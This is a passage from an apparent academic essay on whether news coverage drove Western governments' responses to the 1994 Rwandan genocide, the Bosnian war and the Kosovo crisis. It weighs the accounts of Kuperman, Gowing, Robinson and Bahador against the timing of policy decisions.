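Only two foreign correspondents were in Kigali when the plane came down. One was Lindsey Hilsum, a British freelance on a temporary contract with Unicef. She writes in Thompson's collection that for most of April there were never more than 10 to 15 reporters in Rwanda. Most American news organisations ordered their people out because of the danger. Many television crews arrived and left on the military planes evacuating foreigners, and one French correspondent had strict orders to film the evacuation of French citizens and then leave. Nobody set up a satellite link in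 Kigali until late May. The reporters based in Nairobi, who would normally have flown in, had mostly gone to South Africa, where they expected the late-April election to end in a bloodbath.

Alan Kuperman, a political scientist, identifies four errors in the reporting of the first weeks.

| What news organisations reported | Example | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A renewed civil war | On 11 April *The Times* of London asked who would cease fire against whom | A civil war had resumed, but soldiers and militias were also exterminating Tutsi civilians |
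| Violence dying down | The *New York Times* thought on 11 April that it had "appeared to slacken" | The killing was growing and peaked about a week later |
| A death toll in the low tens of thousands | The *Guardian* gave 20,000 on 16 April, and the *New York Times* repeated the figure on the 18th | The true number was about ten times higher |
| Trouble mainly in Kigali | The first report of a large massacre elsewhere appeared on 16 April | Kigali held 4 per cent of the population, and the killing was nationwide |

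The *New York Times* first reported what looked like "a methodical killing of Tutsi across the countryside" on 25 April. Kuperman estimates that some 250,000 Tutsi were already dead by then, about half of those who would die.

Kuperman partly excuses the reporters. The RPF really was winning a war, and some of its soldiers were taking revenge on Hutu civilians they suspected of extremism. Specialists were slow too, and he found no human rights group that suggested before 19 April that a genocide was under way. But Western governments spent little on intelligence in places like Rwanda and relied on the news for early warning, so he thinks the press must share the blame.

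Hilsum's own first reports show how the mistake arose. On 8 April the *Guardian* carried her account of a city falling into chaos, in which a diplomat told her that "various clans are murdering others". According to Gowing (1997), in *Media Coverage*, she later accepted that some of the few facts she had given the BBC were not quite true. Other journalists were more accurate. Catherine Bond of *The Times*, for example, reported within ten days that the targets were Tutsi and Hutu supporters of the peace agreement, and that trained militias were doing most of the killing.

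Chaon objects to Kuperman's verdict because she thinks the failure lay with editors. On 11 April her colleague Annie Thomas saw soldiers drag wounded men from their beds in a Kigali hospital and bayonet them, and she filed the story the same day. Editors in Paris, London and Washington had dispatches like this one and were better placed than any reporter to piece them together. AFP's editors had grown wary of emotional reports after 1989, when journalists in Romania mistook bodies from a hospital for massacre victims. AFP first used the word "genocide" on 20 April, in a quotation from Human Rights Watch, and for weeks afterwards used it only when quoting others.

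Journalists kept describing the violence as "tribal" after the confusion of April had passed. Melissa Wall, a journalism professor, studied all 38 full-length reports on Rwanda that *Newsweek*, *Time* and *U.S. News and World Report* published in 1994. The words "ethnic" and "tribal" appeared 55 times and "political" 25 times. Experts made up 5 per cent of the sources, although Human Rights Watch was issuing regular, well-documented bulletins. Wall's sample includes reports on the refugee camps, so it doesn't measure coverage of the killing alone. But Harvey, in *The Invisible Genocide*, studied network news from April to mid-July and often found the same stereotype of tribal warfare. Such framing presents the deaths as horrible but impossible to stop.

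### Why the coverage did not change American policy

The Clinton administration had decided to stay out before most of this coverage appeared. Samantha Power, who wrote a history of American responses to genocide, told Frontline's *Ghosts of Rwanda* that policymakers knew the scale of the killing in the early weeks and aimed from the start not to intervene. Six months after the losses in Mogadishu, they did not want another African mission.

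On 3 May Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25, which set conditions for American support of UN peacekeeping. Before backing an operation, officials had to consider whether it served American interests, whether it had clear aims and a realistic end point, and, if American troops would take part, whether Congress and the public would support it. Rwanda had no American bases, no important trade and no critical ally, so it failed the first condition. The directive mostly put existing policy in writing, since the United States had already voted on 21 April to shrink the UN force.

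Livingston thinks a false belief in the CNN effect contributed to the lack of intervention. By his account, officials assumed that television coverage had drawn the United States into Somalia and were determined not to let that happen again. He may well be right about what they believed, but the deaths in Mogadishu gave them enough reason for caution, whatever they thought of television.

Congress had pushed hard on Somalia but did little about Rwanda. Nine members of the House subcommittee on Africa asked Clinton for an active American role "short of committing U.S. troops". On 13 May Senators Simon and James Jeffords asked the White House to support a UN force to stop the slaughter, and Clinton took 27 days to answer. Robert Dole, the Senate Republican leader, said on television that he saw no national interest in Rwanda and hoped the United States would stay out.

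The State Department's Africa officials wanted a larger UN force with a stronger mandate, but their superiors took little interest and the Pentagon sent senior people to argue against it. Prudence Bushnell, who led the department's Rwanda task force, told American RadioWorks that she would never work on such a policy again. Until June, administration lawyers discouraged officials from using the word "genocide", and even then a spokesperson would say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred.

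Politicians disagreed so little in public that journalists had few official critics to quote, as indexing would predict. Rwanda is a weak test of Robinson's model because American policy was firm and the framing was distancing, and under the model either one should have kept the coverage from having much influence.

A newspaper article did have an influence at the United Nations. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, sat on the Security Council and had no national policy on Rwanda to defend. He told Hilsum that an opinion piece by Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch, published in the *New York Times* in mid-April, was key to his understanding of the country. He contacted Des Forges, who gave him and other Council members information that sometimes contradicted what they heard officially. Kovanda then pushed for the resolution of 17 May, in which the Council agreed to send 5,500 troops.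 American officials quibbled over the details and delayed the equipment the African contingents needed, so the resolution did not stop the killing.

France did send soldiers in late June. Its government had armed Habyarimana's regime and was divided over what to do. Stephen Smith, then Africa editor of the newspaper *Libération*, told Hilsum that officers who had opposed the French withdrawal in April used the press to call it racist. Robinson expects hostile coverage to influence a divided government in this way. But France had mixed motives, and protecting an old ally may have mattered more than the press.

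The American public favoured intervention more than the administration's policy did. In polls that Graybill cites, 65 per cent of Americans thought in 1994 that the United States should intervene to stop genocide, with 31 per cent saying always and 34 per cent in most cases. On Rwanda, 75 per cent supported using the military and other means for emergency relief, but only 43 per cent supported intervening to change who held power there. These polls didn't measure how much weight people gave the issue against others, and Graybill concludes that few Americans felt strongly enough to protest or to demand action. Politicians could therefore expect almost no political consequences for ignoring the 65 per cent.

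### The relief operation for the camps

By late July some 500 journalists and technicians were in Goma with satellite equipment, and the refugees led the television news in Europe and North America for two to three weeks. On 22 July Clinton announced what became Operation Support Hope, in which the American military would fly in food and supplies for the UN refugee agency and other relief groups and help secure Kigali airport.

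The public also responded. Oxfam, the British charity, logged 134 calls from donors in June and 6,000 in July, its largest response to an appeal in any month. The American branch of CARE, another relief organisation, advertised in the major newspapers before the exodus to Goma and did not recover the cost. An almost identical advertisement in July did extremely well.

The amount of coverage cannot be the whole explanation. A senior relief official told Strobel that agencies received "virtually no money whatsoever" while television was showing people who had been hacked to death, and that donations came when it showed refugee women and children. Viewers could see how a donation would help in a cholera camp but not how it would help against a militia, though they may have cared as much about the dead. American officials reasoned similarly. One described aid to the camps as "almost a made-to-order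 operation" in a basically benign environment.

Coverage may well have helped bring about this operation. Graybill thinks journalists were again reflecting an agenda set in Washington. But the exodus gave reporters their own reason to go to Goma, about a week before Clinton's announcement, and Hilsum writes that governments responded as thousands of voters were giving money and demanding action. We would need a day-by-day count, like the one for Somalia, to establish whether the coverage or Washington's agenda came first.

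Either way, the response was limited. Gowing calls it a "palliative panic response", motivated more by shame than by determination to end the slaughter. It cost little, risked few lives and did not address the political conflict. The aid also helped soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the genocide and were now among the refugees. On 23 July Clinton told reporters that the old government had slaughtered large numbers of people and that the survivors had fled, as if the people in the camps were the victims.

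### Would accurate early coverage have changed the decision?

The best argument that recognising the genocide sooner would have changed how governments responded starts from how diplomats understood the killing. Philip Gourevitch, an American journalist who wrote a book on the genocide, told PBS that foreign-policy officials treat a civil war as another state's internal affair. The UN usually responds to a civil war by trying to arrange a ceasefire as a neutral party. Richard Dowden, then Africa editor of the *Independent*, argues in Thompson's collection that governments that had recognised the genocide sooner might not have treated the two armies as equals. They might have kept the peacekeepers in place, or encouraged the RPF to take the country faster.

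The timing supports Dowden. The Security Council cut its force on 21 April, four days before the *New York Times* described methodical killing. Britain had a permanent seat on the Council but no embassy in Rwanda, and Dowden writes that its main source of information about events there was CNN. The polls also support him. Americans who heard about a civil war would have thought of the kind of intervention that 43 per cent supported, not the kind that 65 per cent supported. Thompson explains in *The Responsibility to Report* that Dallaire believes coverage never reached the critical mass needed to move leaders during the genocide, and reached it only in July, with the camps.

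Clinton later said that he had not fully grasped what was happening. After the genocide ended, he wrote "How did this happen?" in the margin of articles about it, according to The Atlantic (2001). If he was sincere, prominent and accurate stories in April might have reached him when his officials' memos did not.

Others argue that Washington did not need the press to know what was happening. Dallaire had warned UN headquarters in January of a plan to exterminate the Tutsi, and the American ambassador saw the message. A CIA analysis that month included a warning that half a million people could die if the war resumed. James Woods, then a senior Africa official at the Defense Department, said the government knew by the second week that the killing was planned, although the American press had not yet got the story right.

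Accurate coverage did arrive, but American policy hardly changed. From 25 April, the *New York Times* reported that Tutsi were being systematically killed across the country. The Clinton administration signed its restrictive directive on peacekeeping eight days later, then held up the force that the Security Council approved in May. Officials would not have been undecided even if the same stories had appeared two weeks earlier, because they had made up their minds about African peacekeeping after Mogadishu, long before the plane came down. Better reporting would also have shown the danger to any soldiers sent in, and Belgium had pulled its troops out after ten of them were murdered.

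The case for "no" is stronger for American combat troops than for decisions that would have required little of the United States, such as leaving the existing UN force at full strength or delivering equipment to African contingents on time. Several members of the Council had no fixed position on these decisions, and Kovanda's experience suggests that good information could persuade them, though it did not do so quickly. The article that changed his view came out in mid-April, but his government still joined the unanimous vote on April 21 to cut the force.

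The speed of the killing is the strongest reason to doubt that better journalism could have saved most of the victims. Half of the Tutsi victims were dead by 25 April, so reporters would have had to recognise the genocide in about its first week, and governments would have had to act almost at once. That week, only a handful of correspondents were working in Kigali, which was full of roadblocks, and even human rights organisations were not yet calling the killing genocide.

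## Bosnia, 1992 to 1995: the strongest case for media influence on the use of force

Governments had more than three years to respond in Bosnia, compared with a few days in Rwanda, and television crews worked from Sarajevo, the besieged capital, for most of that time.

The war began in April 1992, after Bosnia declared independence from Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces, backed by Serbia, shelled Sarajevo from the surrounding hills and killed or drove out Muslims and Croats across much of the country, a policy that became known as ethnic cleansing. For about a year, Croat forces and the mainly Muslim government army also fought each other. UN peacekeepers escorted food convoys but had no orders to end the fighting.

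Most of the evidence in Gowing's interviews with officials concerned Bosnia. In *Instant pictures, instant policy*, Gowing (1994) recalled that he had believed live pictures drove foreign policy until the interviews changed his mind.

### How governments responded without changing policy

Film of Bosnian Serb prison camps caused an outcry in August 1992. Roy Gutman of the American newspaper *Newsday* reported on 2 August that guards were killing prisoners at the Omarska camp, and four days later ITN broadcast pictures of emaciated men behind barbed wire. John Fox, then on the State Department's policy planning staff, said the American government had credible reports of the camps by June or July. The day after Gutman's story, the department's spokesman confirmed that it had similar reports, but a day later a more senior official told Congress that it had nothing substantiated.

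The film ended this hedging. President Bush called a press conference and demanded access to the camps. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, postponed his holiday to chair an emergency meeting, where one official noticed "a perceived need to respond, but not a crusading zeal". Washington had known about the camps for weeks, so the pictures probably set the agenda. The Red Cross's delegate for Europe told Gowing that governments would not otherwise have made the prisoners their top priority. The Bosnian Serbs soon closed Omarska and eventually emptied most of the other camps. But the Red Cross took many of the survivors out of Bosnia, which suited Bosnian Serb leaders who wanted the Muslims gone. No Western government gave up its policy of staying out of the war.

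Bill Clinton's presidential campaign called for air strikes that summer to deter attacks on relief agencies. Once in office, he met an obstacle that more coverage could not remove. Daalder (2016), a former official on Clinton's National Security Council, explains that the allies with peacekeepers in Bosnia would not accept air strikes unless the United States also sent ground troops, because the Serbs could attack the peacekeepers in revenge. Clinton refused to send troops. Foreign Policy's *The Bosnian War Cables* (2015) quotes a warning from a White House meeting in February 1993: "The American people will not want to send our boys there."

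The Clinton administration kept changing its mind about bombing. TIME magazine collected its statements from 1993. On 1 April, Clinton said the United States had a national interest in limiting ethnic cleansing, and on 6 May he said it had "fundamental interests" in Bosnia. On 3 June, Secretary of State Warren Christopher said Bosnia did not involve vital interests. In Robinson's terms, American policy was uncertain about air strikes but certain about ground troops.

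European governments were steadier and became skilled at appearing to respond. "TV almost derailed policy on several occasions, but the spine held," a British official told Gowing, adding that the secret was to be seen reacting without disturbing the policy. In closed meetings, foreign ministers asked whether they had to respond to the latest pictures or could wait for attention to fade. Another British official described the London peace conference of August 1992, which opened weeks after the camp film, as "stalling machinery" for public relations.

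Humanitarian aid saved lives, but it also gave governments an answer to critics who asked why they would not intervene. Mohamed Sacirbey, Bosnia's ambassador to the UN, complained that the places with the most cameras were also the best fed. The British airlift for Irma Hadzimuratovic skipped some 400 people on the UN's evacuation list. But the publicity brought offers of 1,800 hospital beds around the world, which the UN refugee agency had been unable to get by asking.

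The safe area at Srebrenica is Gowing's best example of pictures changing a tactical decision. By spring 1993, tens of thousands of Muslims had taken refuge in the town. Serb artillery was shelling it, and food convoys could rarely reach it. Tony Birtley, a freelance cameraman, talked his way onto a Bosnian army helicopter and smuggled out film of the hunger and squalor. The permanent members of the Security Council opposed a safe area because nobody could say what it was or who would defend it. Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, and other members from outside the great-power blocs forced it through on 16 April.

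David Hannay, the British ambassador, told Gowing that the pictures "tipped the resistance". He explained that they had worked on some governments and not others because large states had diplomats, soldiers and spies to tell them about Bosnia, while small ones relied on the news. The Czech ambassador relied on the news in the same way over Rwanda a year later.

The resolution did less than its sponsors hoped. Serb and Bosnian generals were already negotiating a ceasefire at Sarajevo airport when the text arrived, and the UN officers there ignored it because they thought it was unworkable. Gowing still thinks that many lives were saved by Birtley's film and by Philippe Morillon, a UN general who had gone to Srebrenica and publicly promised not to abandon its people. But the peacekeepers sent to the safe areas were a few hundred lightly armed men. They were at the mercy of Serb gunners who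 could turn back their food and fuel, according to The New York Review of Books. Arria later said he had not known "that what we were creating was a trap".

Coverage could also help a government stay out of a war. In April 1993 British soldiers and a television crew found the burned bodies of Muslims whom Croat forces had murdered in the village of Ahmici. Until then most politicians had blamed only the Serbs. A senior official in the prime minister's office told Gowing that images which complicated the story "made it easier for us" to reject air strikes. The Ahmici film was very sympathetic to the victims, but it weakened the case for the action that the government's critics wanted.

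Officials were also careful about the words they used. In *The Pin-Stripe Approach to Genocide*, written while he was a State Department officer, Johnson (1994) accused senior colleagues of knowing that Serb leaders were committing genocide and avoiding the word because it would increase pressure to act. The administration likewise avoided the word over Rwanda in the spring of 1994.

Public opinion put little pressure on ministers. At times more than half of the British public supported armed involvement, but Edward Bickham, an adviser to Hurd, was struck by "how shallow the demand for such action proved to be". Few people wrote letters about Yugoslavia. As with American opinion on Rwanda, people's answers to polls were a poor guide to how much the issue mattered to them.

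Air strikes came closest to happening in the summer of 1993, when Bosnian Serb troops advanced on Mount Igman, outside Sarajevo. Alarmed reports suggested that the city was about to fall, and in August NATO approved a bombing plan. A high-ranking officer told Gowing that television had "wound up" the air strikes. But Glenny points out in *The Return of the Great Powers* that Washington had been advocating air strikes, then drew back when it had the chance to carry them out. NATO did not bomb, though it kept the plan and moved aircraft to Italy.

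### The Sarajevo market and the NATO ultimatum

According to a reporter for The New York Review of Books, a mortar shell came through the roof of the Markale market in Sarajevo on 5 February 1994. It killed 68 people. Television crews were based less than a mile away, and viewers abroad soon saw headless bodies and men loading torsos onto trucks. Four days later NATO told the Bosnian Serbs to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city or face air strikes, and the Serbs withdrew most of the weapons.

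Gowing found that governments had been moving towards a tougher policy for weeks before the massacre, although many people assumed that the pictures had forced NATO to act. On 22 December the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, had told Christopher that if the Americans did not do more, the Europeans would take stronger action alone. In January Serb leaders broke assurances they had given France about the peace talks, which made the French angrier. Hurd went to Washington with a similar message in the week before the massacre. NATO also had a plan and aircraft ready because of the Igman crisis. Robin Renwick, the British ambassador in Washington, said the shelling "would not have triggered action if people were not already thinking about action".

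Clinton's first response was cautious. In *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on Bosnia* (Clinton, 1994), he announced that the United States had flown several of the wounded to a German hospital, asked the UN to speed up its investigation into who had fired the shell, and said consultations with the allies would continue. That Sunday he played golf and discussed health care, because he did not want people to think he was reacting to television. Most of the pressure for an ultimatum came from the French, by telephone.

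The effect of the pictures is hard to separate from the effect of the news that 68 people had died. Hurd condemned the attack on the basis of radio and agency reports, before he or his official had seen any film. The official conceded that Britain would probably have responded more slowly and less firmly if cameras had been unable to reach the site. He also thought the pictures made European ministers feel, two days later, that they had to do more than condemn the attack. Graham Allison, then an assistant secretary of defence, doubted that American policy would have changed without the pictures.

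A bombardment of Srebrenica in April 1993 offers a rough comparison. It killed 56 people, no one filmed it, and no ultimatum followed. But NATO had no bombing plan then, and France had not begun its campaign for tougher action, so the lack of film was only one of several differences.

If coverage influenced Washington, it did so in the first days, when it gave an advantage to officials who already favoured a tougher policy. "Those who wanted to do something seized on it," Allison said. Any such influence did not come through a wave of public demand. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, said that polls showed growing support, but a Gallup poll found Americans in favour of air strikes by only 48 per cent to 43, with conditions. Within three days a figure-skating scandal and snowstorms had pushed Bosnia almost entirely off American television, and NATO issued its ultimatum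 the day after that.

Coverage therefore sped up the policy and perhaps settled an argument among the allies, but it did not create the policy. Gowing also worried that NATO had responded so quickly that it might have punished the wrong side, because by mid-1994 UN investigators would no longer say who had fired the shell. The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later found that it had come from Serb-held territory.

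### Srebrenica falls and the United States threatens force

On 11 July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica. It expelled the women and children and murdered more than 7,000 men and boys. On 23 July the United States threatened air strikes to stop the Serbs from taking Gorazde, another safe area in eastern Bosnia.

Robinson picked this threat as a hard case for the claim that coverage causes intervention, because the usual explanation was that Washington acted to save the UN mission from collapse. In the twelve days between the two events, he found everything his model requires. From 11 to 18 July, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* together ran an average of eight articles a day on Bosnia, ten times their daily average on Somalia before Bush decided to send troops. The CBS evening news led with the fall of Srebrenica from 11 to 14 July.

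The framing also fit the model. Journalists wrote sympathetically about the refugees and blamed Western governments for failing to protect them, calling Western policy "sickly" and describing "one humiliation after another". Meanwhile, officials were debating whether to use force if the Serbs attacked another safe area, so policy on that question was uncertain until the threat to use force settled it.

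Robinson checked this result against two published accounts of the decision, one by the political scientist Susan Woodward and one by Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who negotiated the peace agreement. Both mentioned the impact of coverage. He concluded that coverage was "likely to have been a key factor" in the decision to defend Gorazde, though elsewhere in the same paper he drops the "likely". Robinson (2000), in *The Policy-Media Interaction Model*, more accurately calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a full test.

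The timing favours his argument here, as it did not for Somalia. Heavy, hostile coverage came before the decision, while officials were still arguing. But the coverage began on the day Srebrenica fell, and the town's fall would have alarmed Western governments even if nobody had reported it. It showed that the Bosnian Serbs were willing to overrun a UN safe area and that peacekeepers could not stop them. Any government with troops in Gorazde would have had to decide what to do next. As with the deaths in Mogadishu, the event and the coverage came at the same time, so counting articles cannot separate their effects.

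Indexing is another difficulty. Members of Congress were attacking Clinton's Bosnia policy that month, and the Senate voted on 26 July to lift the arms embargo on the Bosnian government. Some of the criticism in the newspapers probably came from these politicians, who were also pressing the White House directly. Robinson's model allows for journalists to take one side in a dispute among officials, but his figures do not show how much the articles added to the pressure Clinton already faced from Congress.

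The coverage came too late to help Srebrenica. Gowing had written in 1994 that the enclaves were forgotten and that television concentrated on Sarajevo, although people in Srebrenica lived in worse conditions. Most of the murders took place within a week of the town's capture, before the United States had threatened to use force. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *July 1995 Massacre in Srebrenica* dates Clinton's turn towards force to July, when it says the world learned of the massacre. But the scale of the killing became public only in August, when Albright showed the Security Council aerial photographs of suspected graves. Reports in mid-July were mainly about refugees and a humiliated UN, so if coverage influenced the American threat, it did so without pictures of the massacre.

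### The danger of a UN collapse

The rival explanation begins before Srebrenica fell. On 25 and 26 May 1995 NATO aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb targets at the request of the UN commander, and the Serbs took UN soldiers hostage. Governments with troops in Bosnia began to discuss withdrawal more seriously. Clinton had already promised that American forces would help the peacekeepers leave if they withdrew. The Foreign Policy Institute, a Turkish research body, notes in a summary of Daalder's work that this would have required a very large American deployment. Clinton had refused for two years to send ground troops for any other purpose, and he could now have had to send them to cover a defeat.

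This gave his advisers a strong reason to look for a new policy, regardless of television coverage. In June, Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, and his staff began working on what they called an endgame strategy, which combined a diplomatic settlement with a readiness to use force. Daalder (1998), in *Decision to Intervene*, complains that many people have written about the West's failure to stop the war but few about why the United States finally took the lead that summer. Barthe (2016) agrees with him that decision-making inside the administration was crucial.

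Participants' accounts do not settle whether media coverage led Washington to intervene. Robinson cites Holbrooke both for the view that Washington acted to prevent a UN collapse and for the view that coverage mattered. Both views can be true, but Holbrooke's support for each does not show which factor was decisive. Albright told Clinton that Bosnia would absorb his re-election campaign and that people would judge his foreign policy by his response to it. A president might fear that because of the coverage, or because a failed evacuation would be a disaster even without it.

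The earlier crises favour the rival explanation. American policy on bombing had been unsettled since spring 1993, and coverage had often been heavy and critical, so Robinson's model would predict media influence throughout that period. Governments did threaten air strikes in August 1993 and February 1994, but they did not commit to a sustained campaign. The new factor in 1995 was the prospect that the UN mission would fail and American soldiers would have to rescue it.

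The choice of Gorazde also counts against coverage as the main cause. Zepa, a smaller safe area nearby, was already under attack when the allies drew up their threat, but they left it out, and it fell on 25 July. A government responding mainly to pictures of desperate civilians would have had as much reason to defend Zepa. But British peacekeepers were stationed in Gorazde, and Western planners thought Zepa was already lost.

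Coverage may still have played a role alongside the danger to the UN mission. The danger had made the old policy very risky, and a week of reports about Western humiliation may have made delay more embarrassing and helped Lake and Albright win over their colleagues. That would be a smaller effect than Robinson claims, since the threat might still have come a few weeks later without the coverage. One case cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict a threat at about the time it came.

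Government papers might show whether coverage changed the decision. Robinson worked from published accounts, but the CIA's *Bosnia, Intelligence, and the Clinton Presidency* (2013) introduces more than 300 declassified documents about the war. If drafts from before 11 July already proposed defending the remaining safe areas with a major air campaign, coverage can have done little more than speed up the decision. If the proposal first appeared in the following week, in papers that also recorded officials' worries about the press, Robinson's case would be much stronger.

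### Air power but not ground troops

Robinson concluded from Somalia, Bosnia and Clinton's refusal to send ground troops to Kosovo in 1999 that news coverage can push a government into air strikes but not into sending soldiers to fight on the ground. He later attributed this to the body-bag effect in *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics* (2013). Bombing from a safe height lets leaders respond to the suffering in the news with much less risk to their own soldiers.

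That essay gives a different Bosnian example, the bombing campaign that NATO began on 30 August 1995, two days after another shell had killed dozens of people near the same Sarajevo market. The July threat is the better test, because the allies had extended it to the other safe areas by the end of August, and the bombing carried out that earlier decision. According to a book review in Times Higher Education, Gowing likewise holds that graphic images may have accelerated the response to both market massacres, but that governments had already changed their policies. The bombing did not end the war alone. The UK Government's *Bosnia Herzegovina case study* gives more weight to Europe and the United States overcoming their differences and to military events, including a large Croatian offensive that summer.

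The American record in Bosnia fits Robinson's rule. Three times, in August 1993, February 1994 and July 1995, a wave of hostile coverage came shortly before a threat of air strikes. None of this coverage led Clinton to send ground troops into the war. The 20,000 American soldiers who eventually went to Bosnia did so after the warring sides agreed to peace, as part of a NATO force of 60,000.

But each wave of coverage followed a Serb attack or advance, and the attacks gave governments their own reasons to threaten force. The danger of a UN collapse would also produce the same pattern without news coverage, because air power was most useful to Clinton if it spared him from sending troops to evacuate the peacekeepers. And since he was undecided about bombing but never about ground troops, we cannot tell from Bosnia whether coverage failed to change his position on troops because sending them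 was riskier or because he had already made up his mind.

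## Kosovo, 1998 to 1999: massacre images, the air war and the refusal of ground troops

NATO bombed Serbia from March to June 1999 over its treatment of the province of Kosovo, but never sent ground troops to fight there. People who say that television drove the West into Kosovo usually mean the bombing, which followed a year of pictures from massacre sites. But Western governments refused in April to start a ground war, while Serbian forces were driving hundreds of thousands of people out of the province and the coverage was heavier than ever.

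Most people in Kosovo were ethnic Albanians. By early 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force fighting for independence, was attacking Serbian police, and the police and the Yugoslav army were attacking villages they associated with the KLA. Madeleine Albright, by then the American secretary of state, favoured a military response, but most of President Clinton's other senior advisers did not.

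### Pictures of massacres and the decision to bomb

The media scholar Babak Bahador made the fullest study of how coverage affected the decision to bomb. It began as a doctoral thesis, *The impact of globalization on war* (2005), and became a book subtitled *How the News Media Pushed the West toward War in Kosovo*. One of the book's chapters, *The Government during the Kosovo Crisis* (Bahador, 2007), divides the fifteen months before the bombing into seven phases. Three of these each cover roughly the month after a reported massacre: in the Drenica region at the end of February 1998, in the village of Gornje Obrinje that September, and in the village of Račak in January 1999. This allowed Bahador to compare what governments did before and after each set of pictures.

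He first coded and counted Western governments' actions and attitudes. He then examined the substance of their policies, separating strategic changes from two kinds of tactical change, and searched decision-makers' statements after each massacre for signs that coverage had played a part.

*Wpływ efektu CNN na odbiór wydarzeń w Kosowie* (Malinowski, 2009) reprints Bahador's figures for airtime on Kosovo in the main evening programmes of ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN. The table shows selected weeks.

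| Week beginning | Minutes on the four channels | Events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 1998 | 35 | Killings in Drenica |
| 8 March | 40 | Reporters reach the area |
| 22 March | 3 | No major event |
| 14 June | 49 | NATO air exercise near the Yugoslav border |
| 16 August | 0 | Serbian summer offensive |
| 27 September | 61 | Reporters reach Gornje Obrinje |
| 11 October | 88 | NATO orders its air forces to prepare to bomb |
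| 10 January 1999 | 10 | Killings at Račak at the end of the week |
| 17 January | 58 | NATO holds an emergency meeting |
| 14 February | 86 | Peace talks at Rambouillet, near Paris |
| 14 March | 80 | Last diplomacy before the bombing |

Serbian forces killed 24 Albanians in Drenica after four policemen died in a clash. A few days later they killed 51 members of the Jashari family, whose head had helped found the KLA. The authorities let journalists in on 8 March to see the dead "terrorists", but the journalists focused on ruined houses and frightened villagers. Their coverage was still fairly even-handed. Of 22 network stories in the week after the pictures arrived, 11 gave both sides, nine favoured the Albanians and one favoured the Serbs. Albright asked Congress and the European allies to take a tougher line, but neither supported her.

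The coverage was more one-sided after Serbian forces killed 36 civilians, including women, children and old people, in and around the village of Gornje Obrinje. The networks again ran 22 stories in a week, but this time 17 favoured the Albanians and none the Serbs. On 13 October NATO ordered its air forces to get ready to attack. Milošević, the Yugoslav president, then agreed to let unarmed international observers into Kosovo.

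Serbian forces took Račak on 15 January 1999 after several hours of fighting with the KLA. The next morning journalists and observers found 45 bodies there. Villagers and human rights workers said that Serbian forces had led 23 men to a nearby hill and shot them, while the Serbian authorities said the dead were guerrillas killed in battle. William Walker, the American diplomat in charge of the observers, was visibly shocked, and his presence made the reports of a massacre more credible. According to Malinowski, American representatives at an emergency NATO meeting on 17 January demanded the bombing of Belgrade. The allies first tried peace talks at Rambouillet, and NATO started bombing on 24 March after Serbia refused the terms.

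Malinowski also writes that 86 per cent of Americans sided with the Albanians after Račak. He cites no poll, and the number looks like another count of news stories, so it is poor evidence that public opinion had changed.

According to Bahador (2011), in *Did the Global War on Terror end the CNN effect?*, official American policy was against intervention when the killings began, and most members of the National Security Council supported that policy. In his account, each massacre gave Albright a stronger argument. Some of her colleagues changed their minds and others found their position harder to defend, until there was enough support inside the government to change the policy. He believes Račak mattered most and "shifted the entire political landscape".

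His own tests support this less firmly than the book's subtitle suggests. He concedes that the counting and coding produced "no precise evidence of policy change" and no direct link between policy shifts and the coverage. His case therefore rests on a closer reading of policy and officials' comments. The comments are weak evidence, because a politician may mention a massacre to justify a decision made for other reasons. For example, when Clinton urged people on 19 March 1999 to remember the innocent men, women and children killed at Račak, the bombing was five days away and he had every reason to build support for it.

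### What already pointed towards force

NATO was moving towards air strikes before reporters reached Gornje Obrinje. In June 1998 its air forces held an exercise near the Yugoslav border as a show of strength. On 23 September the UN Security Council demanded a ceasefire, and a day later NATO issued its first formal warning that it might use air power. The killings at Gornje Obrinje took place on 26 September. The October order continued a policy that governments had already begun, so the pictures can at most have made that step quicker or easier.

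Bahador cites an Uppsala University database that recorded 1,711 deaths in the former Yugoslavia in 1998. The killings in Drenica and Gornje Obrinje account for little more than a hundred of them. Most of the others died while the networks were showing very little of Kosovo, including two weeks in August when they showed nothing at all. NATO's first warning came at the end of the summer offensive, which suggests that governments were responding to the fighting and the refugees, whether or not television covered them.

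Official action also drew at least as much coverage as the massacres did. The NATO exercise in June got more minutes of coverage in a week than Drenica had, and the Rambouillet talks got more than Račak. Two of the three busiest weeks were in October, when much of the news must have been about the threat to bomb. Almost half of the coverage in the year before the war fell within four weeks of one of the three massacres, but those weeks include the October threat, so the massacres prompted less of the coverage than that figure suggests.

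The four channels went from 10 minutes on Kosovo one week to 58 the next because of what reporters and observers had found in Račak, not because of an official announcement. Even so, the American demand for bombing came only a day after the discovery, too soon for days of critical coverage to have worn down a reluctant government. Walker could also tell Washington directly what he had seen, whether or not a camera was present. Pictures of Račak may have mattered more in the following weeks, when the United States had to persuade hesitant allies.

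The killings at Račak also challenged NATO. The observers were in Kosovo because NATO had threatened air strikes in October, and the killings suggested that Milošević no longer took the threat seriously. NATO governments had to carry it out or admit that it was empty, and they would have faced that choice even if the networks had ignored the village. An empty threat looked worse after Bosnia, where years of threats had failed to protect civilians.

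Bahador thinks these earlier moves are compatible with a CNN effect. He complains that critics dismiss every supposed case by finding somebody in government who already wanted to intervene. He argues that somebody always does, and that coverage matters because it helps that person win, so the options "need to be in play already". This claim is reasonable, and it fits Albright's case, since she was isolated in March 1998 and had prevailed a year later. It is also much more modest than Kennan's worry that coverage takes the decision away from officials.

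Nobody has shown that Albright would have lost without the pictures. Robinson later listed the Kosovo bombing as an example of the use of air power, which he considered the most that media pressure could achieve. The evidence suggests only that the pictures probably helped the government carry out a bombing threat it was already making.

### No ground war, despite the refugees

NATO governments expected Milošević to give in quickly. An international commission, whose findings Balkan Witness reproduces, called this "a major mistake" and faulted NATO for underestimating the obvious risk that Serbia would attack the Kosovo Albanians. Serbian forces sharply increased the expulsions once the bombing began. Television crews filmed the refugees arriving in camps across the border. NATO aircraft, flying above 15,000 feet for their pilots' safety, could do little to protect the people still in Kosovo.

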